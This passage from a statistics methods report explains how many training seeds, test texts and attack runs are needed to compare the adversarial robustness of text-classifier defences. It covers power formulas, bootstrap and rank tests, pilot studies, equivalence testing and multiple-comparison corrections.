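Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. With five models per method, a paired t-test has 4 and an unpaired one has 8, so pairing raises the critical t value from 2.31 to 2.78. Pairing therefore narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation between matched scores is above about 0.3 (own calculation). Five pairs are too few to measure that correlation well, so the experimenter should decide before seeing the scores whether to pair, based on what the methods share.

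The hardware and software should match as well. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different graphics processors and versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Krishnamachari recommends running both methods under each set of conditions and randomising their order, so that changes on the machine don't consistently favour one of them.

### Resampling models and texts together

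For two text defences with R models each, the Multi-Bootstrap by Sellam and colleagues works as follows.

1. Average the K attack outcomes for each text and trained model.
2. Draw R models of each method with replacement. If the models come in matched pairs, draw the pairs.
3. Draw N texts with replacement, and use the same draw for every model of both methods.
4. Calculate the gap between the two average scores.
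5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

If the baseline has only one trained model, you can't resample baseline models, so Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the new method alone, with the baseline's score beside it.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few models. With three, one draw in nine contains the same model three times. The bootstrap also underestimates the models' contribution to the standard error, on average by about 18% with three models and 11% with five (own calculation). The t-interval is safer at these sizes, although it omits the variation from the choice of texts if every model uses the same ones.

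### Why more seeds cannot replace more texts

A shared set of texts favours one method by the same amount in every run. If one defence is better on short reviews and the sample happens to contain many of them, its lead will survive any number of retrained models. Let σ_X be the standard deviation, across texts, of the expected gap between two methods. If both methods have the same σ_T and σ_I, and their models are unpaired, then

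variance of the gap = σ_X²/N + 2σ_T²/R + 2σ_I²/(RK)

Adding models does not reduce the first term. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes the reverse case for benchmarks graded by language models, where adding test items cannot remove the variance from the choice of judges.

The table gives the standard error of the gap in percentage points when each model is attacked once. It assumes σ_X is 0.25 and σ_T is 2 points whatever the number of texts. Independent noise is larger in a smaller sample, so σ_I is 1 point on 1,000 texts and 3.2 points on 100 (own calculation).

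| Trained models per method | 100 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| unlimited | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Testing five models on 1,000 texts gives a more precise comparison than testing any number of models on 100 texts. MaskPure's film-review results come from only 100 texts, so training more models alone could not have shown whether its half-point lead was real.

Estimating σ_X needs care because the average gap on each text still contains noise from the limited number of runs. Wang subtracts this noise before interpreting the spread between questions. In one of his tests with five answers per question, leaving out this correction produced a 70% error, even with 2,000 questions.

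The standard error has to include σ_X for a claim about news items or film reviews in general, but doesn't need it for a claim about one fixed benchmark. Zhou and colleagues calculated intervals with and without σ_X and compared them with one that treated all 495 runs of a language model as independent. That interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbours in their ranking were inconclusive.

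## How many seeds a gap of a given size needs

A comparison can fail to detect a real gap because it includes too few trained models. Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The standard error of the measured gap then determines how many trained models each method needs.

### From the standard error to the number of runs

Suppose each method has n trained models, and single runs of the two methods have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The measured gap between the two means has the standard error

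SE = √[ (σ₁² + σ₂²) / n ]

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a gap if the measured value lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured value varies around the true gap Δ. It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.84 standard errors below Δ. The true gap must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 · (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

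or 15.7σ²/Δ² if both methods have the same spread.

RSMI had a standard deviation of 2.10 points on RoBERTa. With that value, the formula gives 70 runs per method for a 1-point gap, 18 for a 2-point gap and 3 for a 5-point gap. With FreeLB's standard deviation of 8.57 points, a 5-point gap needs 47 runs per method.

These counts are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known, whereas a t-test estimates it from the same runs. Adding one run per method corrects most of the error. The table gives the corrected counts for 5% significance and 80% power, assuming both methods have the spread shown (own calculation).

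| Standard deviation, with an example | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (RSMI on BERT) | 13 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.10 (RSMI on RoBERTa) | 71 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| 8.57 (FreeLB on RoBERTa) | 1,154 | 290 | 48 | 13 |
| 14.84 (RepNoise after 20 passes) | 3,459 | 866 | 140 | 36 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, uses the same formula. With its measured standard deviation of 5 points, gaps of 5, 3 and 2 points need 16, 44 and 99 seeds per method. It warns that only the spread between independent training runs belongs in the formula, since the spread between test prompts and the spread between successive steps of one run measure something else.

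If one method is much noisier than the other, it should get more of the runs. For a given total, the standard error is smallest when each method's number of runs is proportional to its standard deviation. Detecting a 5-point gap between methods whose scores vary as much as those of RSMI and FreeLB on RoBERTa would take about 25 runs each if the runs were split equally. Giving 8 runs to the steadier method and 29 to the noisier one gives about the same power with 37 runs instead of 50 (own calculation).

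For matched pairs of runs, the formula becomes

number of pairs ≈ 7.85 · s_d² / Δ²

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Krishnamachari rounds the factor to 8. With equal spreads and a correlation of ρ between matched scores, s_d² is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The small-sample correction is about two extra pairs. At a standard deviation of 2.10 points and a correlation of 0.5, a 2-point gap needs 11 pairs, compared with 19 unpaired runs per method (own calculation).

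### What three, five or ten runs can detect

Most teams have a fixed budget, so they need to know the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap they would detect with 80% power. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) estimated the power of several tests by simulating thousands of comparisons. The second column below gives its results for Welch's test with normally distributed scores. The other columns give this report's calculations for an ordinary t-test.

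| Runs per method | Power for a gap of one standard deviation | Minimum detectable difference, in standard deviations | The same in points, if σ = 2.10 | The same in points, if σ = 8.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 27% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.8 |

Three runs per method can reliably detect only gaps of about three standard deviations or more. Welch's test needs a slightly larger gap because it doesn't assume equal spreads, which lowers its power. With three runs per method, it detected a gap of two standard deviations in 37% of the simulations, compared with 47% for the ordinary t-test.

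When small experiments have low power, their significant results also tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes have the wrong sign, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Suppose the true gap is 2 points, the standard deviation is known to be 2.10, and each method has three runs. The standard error is 1.7 points, so only a measured gap of at least 3.4 points is significant (own calculation). Every significant result in the right direction would then overstate the true gap by at least two thirds.

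*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared two ways of resampling training data, first with three seeds and then with 100, and in one comparison the average difference changed sign. With three seeds, the differences were +0.0094, −0.0110 and +0.0250, which average +0.0078 (own calculation). Over 100 seeds, the average was −0.0035 (p = 0.014).

### Planning from a pilot

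All these calculations need an estimate of the standard deviation, and three runs give a very imprecise one. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate. An estimate of 2.10 points from three runs is therefore consistent with a true value from 1.1 to 13.2 points. Detecting a 2-point gap could then take anywhere from 6 to about 685 runs per method (own calculation).

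Underestimating the standard deviation is more harmful than overestimating it, because it leads a team to plan too small an experiment. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) worked through a case with a true standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.9. With a correct estimate, a team would plan 17 runs per method. A pilot of five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 0.4, in which case the team would plan only 7. With 7 runs per method, a one-sided t-test would have about 48% power instead of 80% (own calculation).

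Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, followed by a main experiment with somewhat more runs than the formula gives. With 20 runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation narrows to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate (own calculation). This advice is sound but requires many runs for text defences. If the standard deviation is 2.10, the pilot alone would use more runs than a test for a 2-point gap.

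Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested an approach that takes less compute, using a public collection of 1,000 image networks that differ only in their training seed. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, used it to calculate the required number of runs, and then drew that many new runs. They aimed for 80% power to show that two identical methods perform alike, but succeeded only 66% or 60% of the time, depending on the precision required. The pilot estimate was often too low, partly because a few seeds produced much worse networks and small pilots often missed them. Even a pilot of ten runs included none of the worst 5% of seeds 60% of the time.

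Replacing the pilot variance with its upper 80% confidence bound raised the success rates to 80% and 78%. The average number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 in one case and from 77 to 121 in the other. With five pilot runs of each method, the bound is 1.74 times the pooled variance. For a pilot standard deviation of 2.10 points and a 2-point gap, using the bound raises the planned number of runs per method from 19 to 32 (own calculation).

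Knopov and Shvai also advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test. If the pilot scores determine how many more runs to collect and are also included in the test, the test may no longer have its stated error rate.

A pilot is even less suitable for choosing Δ, because the gap between two small samples is mostly noise and a team is more likely to pursue a method after a lucky pilot. A better choice for Δ is the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as the gain that would justify a defence's extra computation.

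### Welch's test, the bootstrap and ranks

In one demonstration in *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues compared two identical reinforcement-learning programs with five seeds each. Welch's test still gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval excluded zero. Such false positives should occur in 5% of comparisons, so they checked the rate by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one program into two random groups. For small groups, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%.

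In 2018, Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. After larger simulations in 2019, they raised that minimum to 50.

Krishnamachari gives nearly opposite advice for computer science in general. He recommends bootstrap intervals and rank tests by default, although he prefers t-intervals below about eight runs. His reasons apply mainly to measurements such as response times, where a few extreme values can dominate the mean. For three to ten robustness scores per method, the simulations support using Welch's test.

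Non-normal scores also make Welch's test less reliable. When at least one method had strongly skewed scores, the test's false-positive rate rose to about 10% in some of the 2019 simulations, and adding runs did not fix this. When one method's scores had two peaks, the rate was too high with fewer than ten runs. Colas and colleagues suggest a significance level of 1% in doubtful cases, which raises the required number of runs by about half (own calculation).

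Rank tests are often used for skewed data, but they work well only if the two methods' scores have similarly shaped distributions. In simulations with two equally skewed distributions, 20 runs per method and a gap of half a standard deviation, the Mann–Whitney rank test had 63% power, compared with 40% for Welch's test. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, the rank test produced many false positives, and the rate rose with the number of runs. A comparison of FreeLB with RSMI may well pair a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, because FreeLB's scores lie near zero and RSMI's do not.

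If training sometimes fails outright, it helps to report the share of failed runs beside the mean. Estimating that share takes many runs because each run is recorded only as a success or a failure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared networks with and without memory in a simple grid game and recorded whether each run learned one of the tasks. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would take 369.

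Dror and colleagues proposed in 2019 to compare whole distributions of scores instead of means. *deep-significance* (2022), a software package, implements their test, called almost stochastic order. Let A(t) be the score that a share t of method A's runs fall below, and define B(t) in the same way. Method A is better in the strict sense if A(t) is at least as high as B(t) for every t. Real methods rarely satisfy this, so the test measures how badly they violate it:

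ε = [ ∫ (A(t) − B(t))² dt, where B is ahead ] / [ ∫ (A(t) − B(t))² dt, over all t ]

The test gives a cautious estimate of ε that allows for the limited number of runs. A value of 0 means A is better throughout, a value below 0.5 favours A, and a value of 1 means B is better throughout. *Kompetencer* (2022) used the test with five seeds per model to compare classifiers of Danish job advertisements.

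With only three runs per method, leading at every rank is weak evidence that one method is better. On BERT, InfoBERT's lowest, middle and highest scores are all above FreeLB's, so the observed ε is 0. But if two methods were identical, one of them would still lead at all three ranks half the time. With five runs each, one would lead at all five ranks a third of the time (own calculation).

### Three possible conclusions

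A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally robust. With three runs per method, Welch's test fails to detect a true gap of one standard deviation 88% of the time. If the methods are identical and the test's assumptions hold, it gives a non-significant result at least 95% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore almost as likely with the gap as without it.

To show that two methods perform alike, a researcher has to reverse the usual test by assuming that they differ by at least a margin δ, chosen in advance, and checking whether the data rule this out. This equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +δ or more and one against a gap of −δ or less. At the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and +δ. Krishnamachari uses the stricter 95% interval.

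Before the main runs, the team should fix δ, the test, the number of runs and the comparison that matters most. The team can then reach one of three conclusions.

1. If the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero, the experiment has shown a gap.
2. If the 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ, the experiment has excluded a gap of practical size.
3. If neither condition holds, the matter is unresolved.

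Both of the first two conditions can hold at once, in which case the gap is real but too small to matter.

With δ set at 2 points, RSMI's lead over FreeLB on RoBERTa is a proven gap, because its 95% interval runs from 42 to 82 points. InfoBERT's lead over FreeLB on BERT is unresolved, because its interval runs from −20 to +36 points. The comparison between RepNoise and BECON after 20 passes is also unresolved. The second outcome would occur if two methods had 20 runs each, a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a measured gap of 0.3 points. The 90% interval would then run from −0.5 to +1.1 points, which rules out a gap of 2 points in either direction (own calculation).

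Equivalence needs about as many runs as detecting a gap of the same size. If the true gap is zero, the formula that Knopov and Shvai derive gives

n ≈ 17.1 · σ² / δ²

for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 2.10 points and a margin of 2 points, this is 19 runs per method, or 20 with the small-sample correction (own calculation). They don't trust the formula below five runs and recommend five as the minimum.

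Showing that two methods are equivalent takes many more seeds if they differ slightly than if they are identical. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed an earlier study of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The scores measured how well the models recognise unfamiliar kinds of image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean scores differed by 0.0056, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the result was inconclusive. According to their simulation, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical. Twelve runs per method would be enough for identical methods, but about 42 would be needed if the true difference were 0.0056.

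In another collection, ten matched pairs of runs were enough to show that two optimisers differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, but almost no two of those pairs would have shown it alone. The spread across runs differs so much from task to task that no single number of runs suits them all. For the 25 pretrained copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues released, detecting a one-point margin takes five runs per method on SST-2 but 636 on RTE, a small dataset on which training is unstable.

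*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a physics paper that trained each of its models with three seeds, states that its experiments can rule out a large effect but cannot show that there is no effect. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.10 points, the 90% interval extends 3.7 points either way, so even a measured gap of zero would not exclude a true gap of 3 points (own calculation).

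The same paper calls a difference significant if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With three runs per method, this rule has a false-positive rate of about 7%. The usual 5% level requires a difference of about 2.3 pooled standard deviations (own calculation).

### Picking the best of several methods or settings

A 5% error rate applies to one planned comparison. Twenty independent comparisons between equally good methods would produce at least one significant result 64% of the time (own calculation). A defence paper can easily reach twenty comparisons by testing a few attacks, datasets and language models.

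The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.005, and keeping 80% power takes about 70% more runs (own calculation). Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of these extra runs, because only the remaining comparisons need correcting.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false claims among the gaps declared real, rather than the chance of making any false claim. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 0.05/m, and declares real the gaps with that p-value or a smaller one. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, the procedure accepts the first four gaps and Bonferroni accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a table that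 surveys many settings, but Bonferroni is safer when a single false claim would be a serious problem.

When a team reports the best of five noise levels, luck tends to inflate the score, as it does with the best of three runs, and neither correction removes that inflation. The team should therefore measure the chosen version again with new training seeds. The baseline should get the same number of trial settings, because otherwise the comparison partly measures how much tuning each method received.

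### When runs are expensive

Detecting a 1-point gap when the standard deviation is 2.10 points requires training 142 models and attacking each one, and an attack on RSMI can take more computation than training the model. Few teams will do this, but fewer runs can still support a narrower claim.

A team that has to stop early can report its minimum detectable difference. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.10 points, for example, the experiment had at least 80% power to detect gaps of 4.3 points or more. Readers then know that a nonsignificant result is only weak evidence against a 2-point gap. The calculation should use the standard deviation and the number of runs, not the observed gap, because Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed effect.

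Sequential testing, which checks the results partway through and allows an early stop, can save runs when the gap turns out to be large. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate, to about 14% with five equally spaced tests. Pocock's method, which is common in clinical trials, avoids this by using a stricter threshold for every test. With one test halfway and one at the end, the threshold for each is 0.029. Compared with a single test at the end, this design raises the maximum number of runs needed for 80% power by 11%, but it lowers the average number by about 15% if the gap has the expected size (own calculation). These figures assume large samples, so they are only a guide when each test adds fewer than about ten runs.

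Repeating the attack on each trained model usually reduces the number of seeds needed only slightly. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 5-point gap took 43 seeds with one evaluation of each trained model and 36 with three. The reduction was small because most of the variation came from training.

Attacking more texts per model reduces the part of the spread that comes from independent changes in individual texts. Suppose these changes contribute a standard deviation of 1.4 points to RSMI's total of 2.10, the most that 1,000 texts allow. Attacking 4,000 texts per model would then lower the total to 1.7 points and the number of runs needed for a 2-point gap from 19 to 13, but it would raise the number of texts attacked per method from 19,000 to 52,000 (own calculation). That makes sense only if training takes most of the compute.

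More texts help most when the claim is about particular trained models. Card and colleagues studied this case for ordinary accuracy, with two fixed models labeling the same texts. They estimated that a model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 for the comparison to have 80% power. Published improvements on SST-2 averaged 0.57 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

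For two deterministic models, the required number of texts depends on how often they disagree. If u is the share of texts that exactly one model classifies correctly, and Δ is the gap written as a fraction, then

number of texts ≈ 7.85 · u / Δ²

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of the texts, detecting a 1-point gap between them takes about 7,850 texts, slightly more than the whole AG News test set. With 1,000 texts, the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 points (own calculation). Defences under attack probably disagree more often than accurate models do on ordinary text, so comparing them would take even more texts.

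If a released model is stochastic, the team can repeat the attack without retraining. Suppose randomness in prediction and in the attack gives the results for each of two released classifiers a standard deviation of 0.63 points on 1,000 fixed texts. Eight attacks on each classifier are then enough to detect a 1-point gap (own calculation). The conclusion would apply only to those two models on those texts.

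In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten fixed language models play each other in five short games. The share of pairs they could tell apart stopped rising at about 150 seeds, and they used 300. They also tested systems that learn, over 300 rounds, which model to use. To limit the cost, they ran each of these systems with one seed, so they could not measure how much the systems' ranking would change in a second run.

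### When three runs are enough

Gaps that are large relative to the variation between runs need few seeds. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a new design for language models against three alternatives, with three seeds per design. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the training data. The new design had the lowest prediction error, and one-sided Welch tests gave p-values below 0.005 against all three alternatives. One of the gaps was 0.0153 on the paper's error scale, about 5.5 times the standard deviation across runs. Its p-value of 0.0017 would remain significant after doubling for a two-sided test and correcting for three comparisons (own calculation).

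RSMI's 61.8-point lead over FreeLB is similar, and more runs would mainly improve the estimate of its size. MaskPure's 24.3-point lead on AG News would also need only three runs per method if both methods had standard deviations below about 8 points (own calculation). Nobody has published those standard deviations, so the three runs would still be needed to check whether they are that low.
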